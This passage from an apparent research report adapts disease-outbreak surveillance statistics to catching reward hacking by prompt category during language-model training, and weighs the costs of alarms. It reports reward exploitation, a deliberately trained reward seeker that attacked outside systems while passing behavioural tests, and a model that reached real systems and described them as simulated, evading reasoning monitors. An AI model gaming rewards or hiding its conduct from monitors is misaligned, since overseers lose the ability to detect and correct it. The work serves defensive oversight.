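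Waiting solves this problem if the rise lasts. After five steps the right group has 95 cases against an expected 50, which would happen by chance with probability well under one in a million. The wait depends on how well the group matches the outbreak. The table gives approximate delays for a CUSUM tuned to the rise, with the threshold of 13.1 needed for 503 charts.

| Group that the analyst charts | Expected cases per step | Actual cases per step | Delay in steps |
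|---|---|---|---|
| The ten affected categories | 10 | 19 | 4 |
| The same ten and ten unaffected ones | 20 | 29 | 7 |
| Five affected categories and five unaffected ones | 10 | 14.5 | 15 |
| All 100 categories | 100 | 109 | 33 |

Adding ten unaffected categories to the right group nearly doubles the detection delay. Charting five of the affected categories and no others would double it to about eight steps. Replacing five affected categories with five unaffected ones almost quadruples it. Making the group somewhat too large or too small therefore delays detection less than replacing affected categories with unaffected ones.

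### Weaker monitors and smaller batches

The 1% flag rate assumes a very clean monitor. The error-prone monitor described earlier catches 60% of exploits and flags 5% of honest rollouts. If exploitation in one category rises from nothing to 10%, that monitor flags about 11 rollouts instead of 5. The probability of 11 or more flags without any exploitation is 0.014, so we would expect one or two of the 100 categories to reach that count by chance at every step. A CUSUM would need about five steps to raise an alarm with this monitor, compared with one step with the clean monitor.

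The narrow rule from the same example catches only 20% of exploits but flags 0.1% of honest work. Its expected count rises from 0.1 to 2.1, and a CUSUM on that count needs about three steps to raise an alarm. The rule gives the earlier alarm despite missing most exploits because it has so few false positives.

Correlation between rollouts of the same prompt causes a larger error. With 16 rollouts per prompt, a category's 100 rollouts come from about six prompts, and one prompt could account for all ten flags. If the correlation is 0.3, as assumed before, roughly one prompt in 430 would have ten or more flags in a normal step. The run samples about 600 prompts per step, so this would happen somewhere in most steps, and the probability of 1 in 10 million would be far too low.

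The example also assumes more rollouts per step than many runs have. A typical step in Deng and colleagues' experiments had 256, which would give each of 100 categories fewer than three. Detecting the rise from 1% to 10% in one category would then take about 32 steps instead of one. A run of that size can support perhaps five or ten categories, and an outbreak in a small part of one category would be diluted by the rest of it, just as it would be in the total.

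Sampling more rollouts per prompt is a poor way to increase power. Deng and colleagues found that it can make exploitation start earlier, presumably because the model is more likely to find a rare exploit and be rewarded for it. Extra rollouts from the same prompt also add little information when they are correlated. Sampling more prompts from the category would increase power more.

### How early a growing exploit triggers an alarm

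The examples so far assumed a sudden rise, but a new exploit more often starts rare and grows as training reinforces it. An alarm is then useful only if it comes well before the exploit takes over. Suppose an exploit begins in 1 of every 1,000 rollouts in one category and doubles every ten steps, so that it reaches half of the category's rollouts at about step 90. With the original 100 categories of 100 rollouts, and charts that together give one false alarm per 1,000 steps, the alarms would come at roughly the following times.

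| What the chart counts | Step of the alarm | Exploitation in the category at that step |
|---|---|---|
| Flags in the category, clean monitor | 46 | 2% |
| Flags in the category, error-prone monitor | 66 | 10% |
| Flags in the whole run, clean monitor | 73 | 16% |

The charts in the first two rows are designed to detect a doubling, and the chart of the whole run is designed to detect a 10% rise. The chart of the clean category gives 44 steps of warning, 27 more than the chart of the whole run. If the exploit doubled every three steps instead, the category chart would raise an alarm at step 17, only ten steps before the exploit reached half of the category.

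These are average paths that assume perfect baselines, so real alarms would vary around them and usually come later. The chart of the total is especially sensitive to baseline error, because it is designed to detect a 10% rise in 100 cases, and a 5% error in the baseline would be half the size of that rise.

### Outbreaks injected into real health data

Simulations with real background data better show what happens when the baseline is imperfect. In the comparison cited for false alarms in the section on scan statistics, Neill tested twelve scans, combining three scores with four ways of forecasting each zip code's normal count. The background data were four sets of records from Allegheny County: emergency visits for respiratory complaints, and sales of thermometers, cough medicine and fever medicine.

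Neill added 12,000 artificial outbreaks to these records, 1,000 for each dataset and size. Small outbreaks affected 1 to 10 zip codes, medium ones 10 to 20, and large ones the whole county. Each lasted a week and grew steadily. A small outbreak in the emergency data added, on average, 3 visits on the first day, 6 on the second and 9 on the third. Nine extra visits is a large increase in an area that normally had about two, and it is close to the nine extra flags in the example above.

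Each scan used a threshold that gave one false alarm a month. The table shows the share of outbreaks detected and the average number of days to detection, counting a missed outbreak as seven days.

| Data and size of outbreak | Kulldorff's score | Expectation-based Poisson score |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits, small | 3.7 days, 85% | 3.2 days, 90% |
| Emergency visits, medium | 3.1 days, 98% | 2.5 days, 99.8% |
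| Emergency visits, large | 6.1 days, 35% | 2.5 days, 100% |
| Cough medicine, small | 2.1 days, 99.5% | 2.6 days, 99% |
| Cough medicine, medium | 2.3 days, 100% | 2.6 days, 99.9% |
| Cough medicine, large | 5.7 days, 61% | 3.1 days, 99% |

In the two datasets with high counts, Kulldorff's score detected small and medium outbreaks earlier than the expectation-based score, by about half a day for cough medicine and more than a day for fever medicine. A likely reason is that sales in all zip codes rise and fall together, and comparing each area with the rest of the county removes these shared swings.

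When an outbreak covers the whole county, the same comparison removes most of its signal. Kulldorff's score detected between 11% and 61% of these outbreaks, depending on the dataset and the forecast. In the low-count data, it began to perform worse once an outbreak covered more than a third of the zip codes.

With about one flag per category, a training run's counts are closer to the emergency visits, which averaged 0.4 per zip code each day, and this favors the expectation-based score. But shifts that affect all categories at once would make the flags behave more like medicine sales, so it would be sensible to run both scores.

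In Neill's tests, the Gaussian score, which allows for overdispersion, usually took longer to detect outbreaks than the Poisson score, even though all four datasets were overdispersed. This was probably because the thresholds were set from past days and so already reflected the extra variation. An analyst with enough quiet steps to set a threshold may therefore not need a more elaborate score. Better forecasts did speed up detection. In the cough medicine data, adjusting for the recent countywide level cut the time to detect a small outbreak from 4.1 to 2.8 days.

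These results probably overstate how well a scan could detect outbreaks among prompts. Neill's outbreaks were compact circles on a map and the scans searched compact rectangles, so some rectangle always fitted the outbreak fairly well, but an outbreak among prompts may not closely match any group the scan searches.

*Benchmark Data and Power Calculations for Evaluating Disease Outbreak Detection Methods*, by Kulldorff, Zhang and colleagues, also shows the advantage of using location, in simulations of New York. Their hypothetical disease had 100 cases a day across 176 zip codes. They sized each local outbreak so that a test given its location would detect it from one day's data with 99% probability, or 90% in a second set. In an average zip code, an outbreak sized for 99% detection works out to roughly eight cases where 0.6 were expected.

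The space-time scan had good power for outbreaks of nearly every size, and its power rose quickly with each day of the outbreak. It did worse on a long, narrow outbreak along the Hudson River, which circular windows fit badly. A scan of the citywide total detected local outbreaks poorly but was considerably better than the space-time scan at detecting a citywide one, even when the space-time scan included the whole city as a candidate. Searching thousands of circles raises the threshold for every candidate, including the whole city. A chart of the total should therefore have its own false-alarm allowance, separate from the one for clusters.

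### Scans against running sums

Neill's scans used only the current day's counts, so they could not add up evidence over time. This limitation is central to the criticism, mentioned in the section on CUSUM, that scans are less efficient than running sums. Woodall, Marshall and colleagues (2008), in *On the use and evaluation of prospective scan methods for health-related surveillance*, related these scans to the moving-average chart of industrial quality control, which averages only the latest observations.

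The criticism is easy to reproduce for a small, lasting rise. If a category goes from 10 cases per step to 12, its average score in a scan with windows of up to seven steps never exceeds about 1.3, while a CUSUM reaches a threshold of 6.9 after about 37 steps. If the category jumps from 10 to 30, both methods would raise the alarm immediately.

Kulldorff does not appear to have answered this point directly. His 2015 reply with Kleinman, as summarized by Allévius and Höhle, addressed the separate question of significance levels in repeated searches. He came closest to a defense in the New York simulations, where he and his colleagues used windows of up to three days. They acknowledged that a short window can substantially reduce power for slowly emerging outbreaks, but noted that a late alarm may not benefit public health.

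That defense is weaker for training. An alarm after 37 steps may still be early enough to save a checkpoint, and we would expect a slow rise from an exploit that the model is only beginning to learn. Longer windows would remove much of the scan's disadvantage but would add more candidates. The dispute concerns only how to use the past once the analyst has chosen a cluster, and choosing the wrong cluster can reduce power more.

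*Spatio-Temporal Disease Surveillance* introduces the forward selection scan, which first smooths the counts, giving older days progressively less weight. It then cuts the map in two where one side departs most from its expected count, and repeats this on the pieces. Finally, it discards every piece without a significant excess. The user doesn't have to choose the cluster's size or shape in advance.

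The study compared this method with a simple scan that used a fixed window of 10 by 10 cells and 10 days. The map had 40 by 40 cells, and both methods gave a false alarm about every 100 days. The table shows the average number of days to an alarm for outbreaks covering 40 cells.

| Outbreak | Rise | Forward selection scan | Fixed-window scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 4 cells, inside the map | 1.5 times normal | 27.0 | 13.7 |
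| 10 by 4 cells, inside the map | 3 times normal | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 20 by 2 cells, along an edge | 1.5 times normal | 24.6 | 40.0 |
| 20 by 2 cells, along an edge | 3 times normal | 3.5 | 6.4 |

For the smallest rise, moving the outbreak to the edge of the map and stretching it nearly tripled the fixed scan's detection delay but hardly changed the flexible method's. For a small rise inside the map, though, the fixed scan was about twice as fast, so the flexible method is slower when the shape the fixed scan assumes is roughly right.

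The run lengths look too short for the stated rates. The outbreak area normally has 0.4 cases a day, and even at ten times that rate it would have three or more cases on only 76% of days. Yet both methods reportedly detect that outbreak on the first day almost every time. The ranking of the methods may still hold, but the run lengths are not a sound basis for planning.

### Sequential detectors on language models

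Trials of CUSUM charts on language models have so far involved other kinds of failure. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested them on 100-turn dialogues in which a model had to track something like a budget or the stock in several warehouses. A program computed the correct answer at every turn. In 18 of the 30 dialogues per model, the questions became harder or easier at set points, and a good detector should have flagged the change within 33 turns.

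A CUSUM on the model's accuracy detected 6 of 18 changing dialogues with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. Much of this failure came from the monitor's design. It averaged accuracy over 20 turns and ignored the first 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. A version designed afterwards, which used the raw scores and took turns 1–30 as the baseline, detected 14 of 18 with Llama and 15 of 18 with Gemma. It also gave false alarms in 3 of the 12 unchanging Llama dialogues, because its thresholds came from a different model.

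The rest of the problem was a lack of data. Şenol derives the smallest change that a threshold on an average can detect:

$$\delta = \frac{z_{1-\alpha}\,\sigma_0 + z_{\beta}\,\sigma_1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of independent outcomes in the average, and $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ are the standard deviations of a single outcome before and after the change. The two $z$ values, from the normal distribution, are 1.64 for a 5% chance of a false alarm and 0.84 for 80% power. With 20 outcomes and a usual accuracy of 80%, the smallest detectable drop is 24 percentage points. Pooling 18 dialogues reduces it to about 5 points.

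The same formula gives a rough guide for prompt categories. The table applies it to the error-prone monitor and converts the results to true exploitation rates, showing how far the true rate must rise from zero for a single analysis of the data to detect the rise 80% of the time. The last column divides the 5% false-alarm allowance among 100 categories.

| Rollouts in the category | Category chosen beforehand | Any one of 100 categories |
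|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 points | 19 points |
| 1,600 | 2.6 points | 4.3 points |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point | 1.7 points |

With 16 correlated rollouts per prompt, the 4.3 points in the middle row would become about 10. Searching 100 categories less than doubles the smallest detectable rise, whereas having too few rollouts increases it several times.

Şenol's simulations of the actual detectors are consistent with this. With a single dialogue, the detectors caught 80% of drops only when the drops were about 50 points, while pooling 18 dialogues lowered this to 10 points. In the real data, pooling six dialogues let a CUSUM detect every type of change in both models. But this left only two unchanging groups per model to check for false alarms, and one of those four had an alarm. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of clean runs trigger a false alarm would take 59 clean runs without one.

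*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* compares several detectors on 2,700 texts in which annotators had marked every hallucinated word, to find whether improving the score or accumulating it over time matters more. At one false alarm per 100 tokens (short pieces of text), a linear score took 30.8 tokens to detect a hallucination. A better, nonlinear score took 17.9 tokens, and accumulating that score with a CUSUM reduced the delay to 13.4. A recurrent neural network, which can also use earlier context, took 11.5, but this last improvement could be due to chance.

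The better score accounted for about two thirds of the improvement, and accumulation for about a quarter. These delays cover only the hallucinations that the detectors caught, 24% to 40% of the total. If a missed hallucination is counted as a delay lasting to the end of the text, the average delay for the neural network and similar detectors was 56 to 66 tokens.

The result supports improving the monitor before refining the chart. But it probably understates how much accumulating evidence helps during training. The hallucinations lasted about 11 tokens on average, so many ended before much evidence could build up, whereas an exploit that earns reward usually continues until someone intervenes.

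One alternative to a CUSUM is to raise an alarm only after several suspicious observations in a row. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested alarms that required 1, 16 or 64 consecutive flagged tokens, with thresholds adjusted to keep the false alarm rate the same. The longer requirements flagged more of the tokens before a failure, but the first alarm came no earlier because the run of flags had to finish first. Requiring three bad steps in a row during training would involve the same trade-off.

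Grouping rollouts may improve the monitor as well as the statistics. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), language models that saw one sample at a time correctly identified the exploit in 35–41% of cases. Showing them five samples together improved that rate by about 35%. A judge that reads several rollouts from one category at once might therefore notice a pattern it would miss in single rollouts. The models still had more trouble with exploits that depended on meaning, such as manipulating the style of an answer, than with those visible in the code's form.

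### No direct test yet

No published study appears to have applied a scan statistic or a CUSUM to reward exploitation by prompt category. The closest work is Xie's untested proposal for monitoring deployed models, which includes tracking error rates for subgroups.

Wang and colleagues tested an agent on training logs and it found when exploitation began, but those tests did not cover where it began. They also caution that most of the successes in their case studies involved shortcuts with visible traces, such as particular words or a fixed layout.

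The disease simulations show how the methods behave when outbreaks are compact and the background is noisy, but not whether exploits form clusters that an analyst would think to list. Şenol's dialogues and the hallucination study show that sequential alarms on language models need good scores and a lot of data, but both used models with fixed weights.

The runs recorded by Deng and colleagues would allow a direct test once the data are available. An analyst could sort the problems into a few categories, replay each run step by step, and measure how early the category charts raised an alarm, counted in steps before the exploit's takeover, and how often a chart of the total raised one just as early. Runs that never reached takeover could help measure false alarms, provided exploitation stayed flat in them.

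Even that test would overstate how well the methods work in practice, because few real monitors would label exploits as accurately as the program used in the first set of tasks. That program checks the model's test function against a reference solution and a trivial wrong one.

The second set, where the exploit is code that works only on the visible examples, is more realistic. At first, most of these rollouts are ordinary mistakes. Deliberate hard-coding of answers is much rarer, but it eventually dominates. A chart would have to detect the growth of hard-coding against a background of ordinary mistakes, as it would in most production runs.

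### When power is high, low or absent

Power should be high for an exploit like copying finished code in CodeWorld, once someone has written a rule for it. Honest rollouts would almost never match the rule, the log records the environment, and the flaw affects many of the environment's prompts. A handful of flags from different prompts is therefore strong evidence, and a chart for that environment could raise an alarm within a few steps.

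An exploit that depends on something nobody recorded is harder to find, because its cases are scattered over many categories. The analyst must then use a subset scan or the total, and both need a larger rise to detect it. Power is also low when a category has only a few prompts per step, or when an exploit grows so slowly that a moving baseline absorbs it. More data can compensate for scattered cases and small categories, but a moving baseline would still absorb a slow rise.

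More data does not help detect an exploit whose rate never changes. A model that learned an exploit during earlier fine-tuning may use it at a steady rate from the first step, and that rate becomes the baseline. In Şenol's dialogues with the full conversation history, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within the first twenty turns, even when question difficulty stayed constant. The decline began at the first turn, so the baseline data included it, and in most configurations no threshold could keep false alarms at 5%.

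The charts also detect an outbreak slowly, if at all, when the monitor flags rollouts with the exploit barely more often than honest ones. Suppose it flags 5% of honest rollouts and 6% of those with a particular exploit. If every rollout in a category of 100 per step used that exploit, the expected number of flags per step would rise from 5 to 6, and a CUSUM would need more than 120 steps to detect the change.

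The count can even fall if the exploit looks cleaner than honest work. If the monitor flags only 3% of the exploit's outputs, a complete takeover lowers the count from 5 to 3, and a chart for rising counts stays near zero. Something similar happened in Şenol's dialogues with GPT-4o-mini, where the similarity between repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98 while accuracy collapsed. A chart for falling counts would detect the change, but a model that simply made fewer suspicious mistakes would also trigger it.

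## What early detection costs

Early detection requires the monitor to label rollouts and people to investigate its alarms. Pausing or rolling back a run delays training, and staff will suspend some sound environments. Reviewers who see too many false alarms may also begin to dismiss real ones. Late alarms do harm too, and that harm grows faster than the delay if the exploit is spreading.

### Labeling, investigating and stopping

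The cost of labeling depends on the length of the rollouts. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that a task will soon take 64 rollouts of about 500,000 tokens each. At $15 per million tokens, that is $480 each time a run uses the task. (Mechanize builds such tasks, so it has an interest in arguing that buyers should not skimp on them.) A monitor that read all 64 rollouts at $1 per million tokens would add $32, or about 7%.

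Searching transcripts in two stages costs less because a model closely reads only some of them. After Claude models gained access to real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar incidents. It first filtered for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, then had Claude closely review the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that remained. This method would also suit a search for exploits, but either stage can miss things. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had overlooked a set that contained a fourth incident. In a later test, monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed the incident that most concerned Anthropic, because the model kept describing the real systems as simulated.

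Investigating alarms is probably the larger expense. *Syndromic Surveillance*, in Issues in Science and Technology, divides the costs of disease surveillance into acquiring data, running the software and responding to alarms, and describes the last as the most important. If a hospital has 55 cases of flulike illness when 50 are normal, nobody can tell which five are the excess, so someone has to investigate all 55. Similarly, a reviewer with 55 flagged rollouts would have to check them all, which would take about nine hours at ten minutes each. Hodoscope ranks unusual actions first, which could help the reviewer find a first example of reward exploitation sooner.

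Figures from real health systems vary too much to settle what share of costs goes to investigation. In *A cost-effectiveness analysis of three components of a syndromic surveillance system*, which covers four rural counties in China, checking signals took only 0.8% of operating costs, while staff time for collecting data took 34.8%. Training logs are collected automatically, so investigation would make up a larger share of the cost of monitoring training. Even cheap alerts can add up when few of them lead to a case. *Evaluation of Early Warning, Alert and Response System for Ebola Virus Disease* reports a cost of $1.80 per alert in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but finding each case took 242 alerts and cost $438.

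Stopping a run is even more expensive. Mechanize estimates that a training step with 16 tasks uses about $7,700 worth of rollouts, so going back 20 steps would discard about $154,000 worth. The company training the model would also lose time, as Anthropic did when it gave up three days of training on Mythos Preview.

The cost of suspending a sound environment depends on how long the suspension lasts. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, found that tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each to build. One software replica can support hundreds of tasks, so permanently dropping a sound replica with 300 tasks would write off $60,000 to $600,000. Suspending it for a few days costs far less because the computers can work on other tasks in the meantime.

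### Why delay can cost more each day

*Syndromic Surveillance* compares two hypothetical attacks. In one, 90 people breathe in anthrax, which does not pass from person to person. Everyone is already infected by the time of the first alarm, so a fast response can help only with treatment. In the other, 24 people catch smallpox and pass it to 72 more about ten days later. A response as late as day 10 could still prevent some or all of the second wave.

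An exploit that works in only one environment is closer to the anthrax case, although training keeps reinforcing it until someone intervenes. Each step of delay then adds about the same amount of repair work. If the model is carrying the exploit into other environments, each step adds more repair work than the last.

Some of the damage may also be hard to find later. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic deliberately trained on 80 exploitable environments. The model attacked outside systems in simulations, yet it seemed well behaved in ordinary behavioral tests that had no clear grader and no reward for misbehaving. A company that misses an exploit during training therefore can't count on catching its effects before release. This model was exposed to much more exploitation than one missed outbreak would supply, so the experiment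 shows the possible harm from many missed outbreaks but is weak evidence about the harm from one.

### Anthropic's freeze

The main evidence from practice is Anthropic's August 2026 account, which disclosed the Mythos Preview rollback. Anthropic has been building tools to monitor what models learn during training since Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose tendency to exploit rewards it detected only late in training. These tools grew from a handful of classifiers into an automated review of every environment, before and during training runs.

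By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to judge every flagged environment. Exploits and misconfigurations began to appear faster than staff could filter or fix them. Anthropic also found that in a fraction of its runs it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning), which might teach a model to hide its real reasoning. The cause was several misconfigurations in software that had grown messy over time.

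In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. Its engineers rebuilt the underlying software and wrote a specification that every reward and environment must now meet. Meanwhile, the staff responsible for each environment tested and repaired it. The environments that Anthropic flagged during the freeze, over 10% of its production mix, had to be repaired and pass a new certification before returning to training.

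Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training longer than necessary. Other flawed environments went undetected. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to work more closely with environment owners to make the flags more precise. After the security incidents in July, it also paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks while it built a new classifier for them. Most training in those environments has resumed, but some environments remain paused until someone can review them by hand.

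The account is good evidence that human judgment can become the bottleneck, even at a company with extensive automated review. It is much weaker evidence of how much work and delay an alarm causes, because Anthropic does not disclose how often its flags were wrong, how many hours reviewers spent on them, how many environments it had, or how far the freeze delayed its models. Reviewers may have dismissed true flags because most flags were false, which would call for a more precise monitor, or because the flaws were hard to see, which would call for better evidence with each flag. Anthropic plans to improve precision, which suggests that false flags were at least part of the problem.

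### Alarm fatigue

Too many false alarms make people less responsive to real ones. *Automated surveillance of 911 call data for detection of possible water contamination* (Haas, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) describes a system that scanned emergency calls in Cincinnati every hour for signs of contaminated drinking water. It used the space-time permutation scan that Kulldorff and colleagues had tried in New York. Haas and his coauthors had a clear opportunity to see how officials react to a steady stream of false alarms.

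Between January 2008 and May 2009 the system produced 85 alarms, about five a month, and all of them were false. The alarm with the most calls, 34, came during a windstorm. Health officials thought there were too many alarms, so the designers changed the system to require at least 17 calls for an alarm. That rule would have cut the 85 alarms to 7, and the system produced only one more alarm in the following year.

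The new rule made officials more likely to investigate every alarm, but it made the system less sensitive. The average alarm had involved nine calls, and a real poisoning with 16 calls would now go unnoticed. No contamination occurred during the two-and-a-half-year study, so nobody knows whether either version would have detected it. Requiring a similar minimum number of cases in a training run would give up much of the early warning, because a new exploit starts with few cases.

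### The dispute over BioSense

BioSense, a national syndromic surveillance system that the CDC launched in 2003, shows what can happen when nobody records the costs and benefits of alarms. The CDC spent about $184 million on it through June 2008, according to GAO's *Health Information Technology* (2008), an audit for the US Congress. An earlier GAO report had described syndromic systems in general as relatively costly to maintain and largely untested.

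The auditors could not tell whether BioSense was worth the money, because the officials they interviewed did not track the costs or benefits of such systems. CDC staff credited BioSense data with helping to identify ten local health events in 2007. The CDC detected one of the ten before the local health department did.

Seven of the eight state, local and hospital users whom GAO interviewed found BioSense useful for following the size and spread of an outbreak, but those who used it for early detection found it only somewhat useful. One local department complained that the system covered just 7 of its 27 hospitals, and five users objected that they could not look up individual patients. The government replied that BioSense was never meant to replace local systems. GAO interviewed too few users to represent them all, but *Evaluation of the Connecticut Hospital Emergency Department Syndromic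 Surveillance System* describes a similar split. It cites earlier findings that emergency department data are not useful for detecting stomach illness outbreaks early but do help to track seasonal norovirus.

An alert can also reach people who cannot act on it. Eban's *Biosense or Biononsense* describes how a CDC program alerted New Jersey officials to an apparent smallpox outbreak two days before Thanksgiving 2004. The message came with no explanation of where the data came from, what had triggered the alert or what the state should do, and the officials found nobody at the responsible CDC center. The equivalent in training would be a central monitoring team that sends an environment's owner a score without the rollouts behind it.

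A later review, Roman's *Summary of Research into the Costs of Enhanced Public Health Surveillance Systems* (2011), also concluded that the data did not support a full cost analysis, partly because states classified their spending differently and hospitals' costs often went uncounted. A company that trains models could avoid this problem with little effort by recording the hours spent on each alarm, the verdict, and whether a later audit agreed with it.

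### Choosing a threshold by cost

With such records, an analyst could set the alarm threshold based on cost, an idea that comes from manufacturing. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) traces it to Duncan, who published the first cost model for a control chart in 1956, and Taylor, who extended the approach to the CUSUM in 1968.

Suppose that an analyst runs $K$ CUSUM charts with threshold $b$, and that each false alarm takes $r$ hours to review. Outbreaks begin at a rate of $w$ per step, and each step of delay costs the equivalent of $d$ hours of work. $D$ is the information that a chart gains per step during an outbreak. Each chart gives at most $e^{-b}$ false alarms per step, and the delay is about $b/D$ steps, so the expected cost per step is roughly

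$$K r e^{-b} + \frac{w\,d\,b}{D}$$

Raising the threshold makes the first term smaller and the second larger. Setting the derivative to zero gives $K r e^{-b} = wd/D$, and therefore

$$b = \ln\frac{K r D}{w d}$$

In a hypothetical training run with 200 charts and one outbreak every 500 steps, each false alarm takes 4 hours and each step of delay counts as 20 hours. If an outbreak doubles the rate from 1 case per step to 2, $D$ = 0.386 and the best threshold is ln 7,720, or about 9. At this threshold, there is at most one false alarm every 39 steps on average, and the delay is about 23 steps.

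| Threshold b | False alarms in 1,000 steps | Hours reviewing them | Delay in steps | Hours lost to delay | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 496 | 1,983 | 16 | 622 | 2,605 |
| 8 | 67 | 268 | 21 | 829 | 1,097 |
| 9 | 25 | 99 | 23 | 933 | 1,032 |
| 10 | 9 | 36 | 26 | 1,036 | 1,072 |
| 12.2 | 1 | 4 | 32 | 1,264 | 1,268 |

The total changes little for thresholds between 8 and 10, so rough inputs are good enough. A tenfold error in any one input moves the threshold by only 2.3 and the delay by six steps. In this model, setting the threshold too low raises the total more than setting it too high by the same amount, because false alarms multiply quickly as the threshold falls.

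The formula omits the cost of running the monitor because that cost is the same at every threshold, but it still matters for deciding whether to run the charts at all.

The formula also assumes that reviewers judge every alarm correctly. At the best threshold, the number of false alarms per real outbreak is $d/(rD)$, or about 13, regardless of how many charts there are or how often outbreaks occur. Only one alarm in 14 would be real, so reviewers might well start dismissing alarms. If they wrongly dismiss 30% of real alarms, and the chart restarts from zero each time, the average delay grows from 23 steps to 33, which is longer than the delay at the much stricter threshold of 12.2.

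If reviewers caught every real alarm at the stricter threshold, it would be the better choice if they dismissed more than about one in five real alarms at the lower one. Alarm fatigue is therefore a reason to set the threshold higher than the formula gives. Of the figures missing from Anthropic's account, the dismissal rate is the one this calculation most needs.

### When the cost of delay grows exponentially

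For a spreading exploit, the cost of delay may start at $d$ hours per step and then grow at a constant rate $g$. A delay of $T$ steps costs $d(e^{gT}-1)/g$ instead of $dT$. Repeating the calculation with $T = b/D$ gives

$$b = \frac{\ln\big(KrD/(wd)\big)}{1+g/D}$$

| Cost of each further step of delay | Best threshold | False alarms, at most | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 9.0 | One every 39 steps | 23 |
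| Doubles every 10 steps | 7.6 | One every 10 steps | 20 |
| Doubles every 3 steps | 5.6 | Three every 4 steps | 15 |

Faster growth justifies a lower alarm threshold, despite many more false alarms. If the hours lost to an outbreak double every three steps, keeping the old threshold of 9 would raise the loss from about 2,400 hours to 18,000 per outbreak. But reviewing the alarms from the lower threshold would take about 3,000 hours per 1,000 steps, so people could not be the first to respond to every alarm.

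These figures could be too high or too low. They may overstate the harm because a growing exploit produces more flags, which shortens the delay, and because the harm must level off once the model uses the exploit wherever it can. But the formula also uses the average delay, which understates the harm because occasional long delays do disproportionate damage when harm grows exponentially. In a more rigorous setting, *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models* (2026) reaches the same general conclusion that a faster-growing exponential penalty leads to an earlier alarm. The problem is harder than with a constant penalty per step because the penalty for waiting one more step depends on how long the outbreak has already lasted, which nobody can observe.

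The CUSUM can also account for a delay penalty that grows exponentially. In *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, Halme and Koivunen (2026) describe a version by Poor that adds a constant to the sum at every step, equal to the logarithm of the factor by which the penalty grows. Poor showed that this version minimizes the worst-case average penalty for a given average run length.

If the harm doubles every ten steps, the constant is 0.07. A chart that normally drifts down by 0.31 per step then drifts down by 0.24, and it climbs slightly faster during an outbreak. If the harm doubled every two steps, the constant would be 0.35, and the sum would rise on average even without an outbreak. The chart would then raise alarms at nearly regular intervals. When an exploit can spread that fast, regular inspection makes more sense than waiting for a statistical signal.

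### Matching the response to the alarm

Staff can respond to an alarm in stages, as health departments usually do, before starting a four-hour investigation. During the Rugby World Cup in Australia, according to *An automated, broad-based, near real-time public health surveillance system*, an epidemiologist first checked whether the season explained a signal, then examined its size, the patients' ages and how severe their illnesses were. The epidemiologist informed the authorities only if the concern remained. *Electronic Surveillance System for the Early Notification of Community-Based Epidemics (ESSENCE)* explains that successful users of ESSENCE, another American surveillance system, likewise use an algorithm's alerts to decide where a small staff should look, and do not base public health responses on the alerts alone.

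The threshold formula gives a rough scale for such stages in a training run. The table keeps the earlier inputs, with a constant cost of delay, and varies only the cost of responding to a false alarm. These costs are also invented.

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Threshold b | False alarms, at most | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample more rollouts from the category | 0.5 hours | 6.9 | One every 5 steps | 18 |
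| Run a second monitor and read flagged rollouts | 4 hours | 9.0 | One every 39 steps | 23 |
| Suspend one environment | 40 hours | 11.3 | One every 390 steps | 29 |
| Roll back the run | 1,000 hours | 14.5 | One every 9,700 steps | 37 |

**More sampling.** Sampling more, the first response, can shorten the wait for the later ones. Once the sum reaches 6.9, a program can load the latest checkpoint and sample the category again, preferably with different prompts. If the rise is real, about 11 steps' worth of new rollouts will bring the sum to 11.3 on average. If the rise was chance, the same number of rollouts will lower the sum by about 3.5. These rollouts aren't used to train the model, so they can't reinforce the exploit.

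**A second monitor.** A faulty monitor or baseline could push the sum past any threshold, and more rollouts can't correct it. A second monitor of a different kind helps to rule out a faulty monitor. If the first was a language model, for example, the second could be hidden tests. Combining data sources reduced false alarms in *Using digital traces to build prospective and real-time county-level early warning systems*, a study of COVID-19 outbreaks in US counties. The simplest method gave 617 and a method that combined several sources gave 110, though the combined method also gave fewer warnings of smaller increases.

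Before a team suspends an environment, someone should have read the rollouts and confirmed an exploit, or at least failed to find an innocent explanation. Certainty isn't necessary, because suspension is easy to reverse. Suspension is the natural response to a confirmed exploit that depends on a flaw in one environment, because it ends the reward for the exploit while the rest of the run continues.

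A high sum alone should never be enough for a rollback. The analyst also needs a confirmed exploit and signs that it has spread to prompts outside its source, such as the notes to a reviewer on tasks that had no reviewer. Without those signs, suspending the environment is usually enough.

Every stage adds to the detection delay. In England's system for detecting excess hospital deaths, hospitals received a letter 13 to 22 weeks after their figures crossed the threshold, according to *National hospital mortality surveillance system*. If each step of delay does the same harm, a slow review adds to the total harm but does not change the best threshold. If the harm per step grows, the best threshold does change. For example, when review takes ten steps and the harm per step doubles over that time, the best threshold drops from 7.6 to 7.0, though speeding up the review would be better than lowering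 the threshold.

### Fixing environments before training

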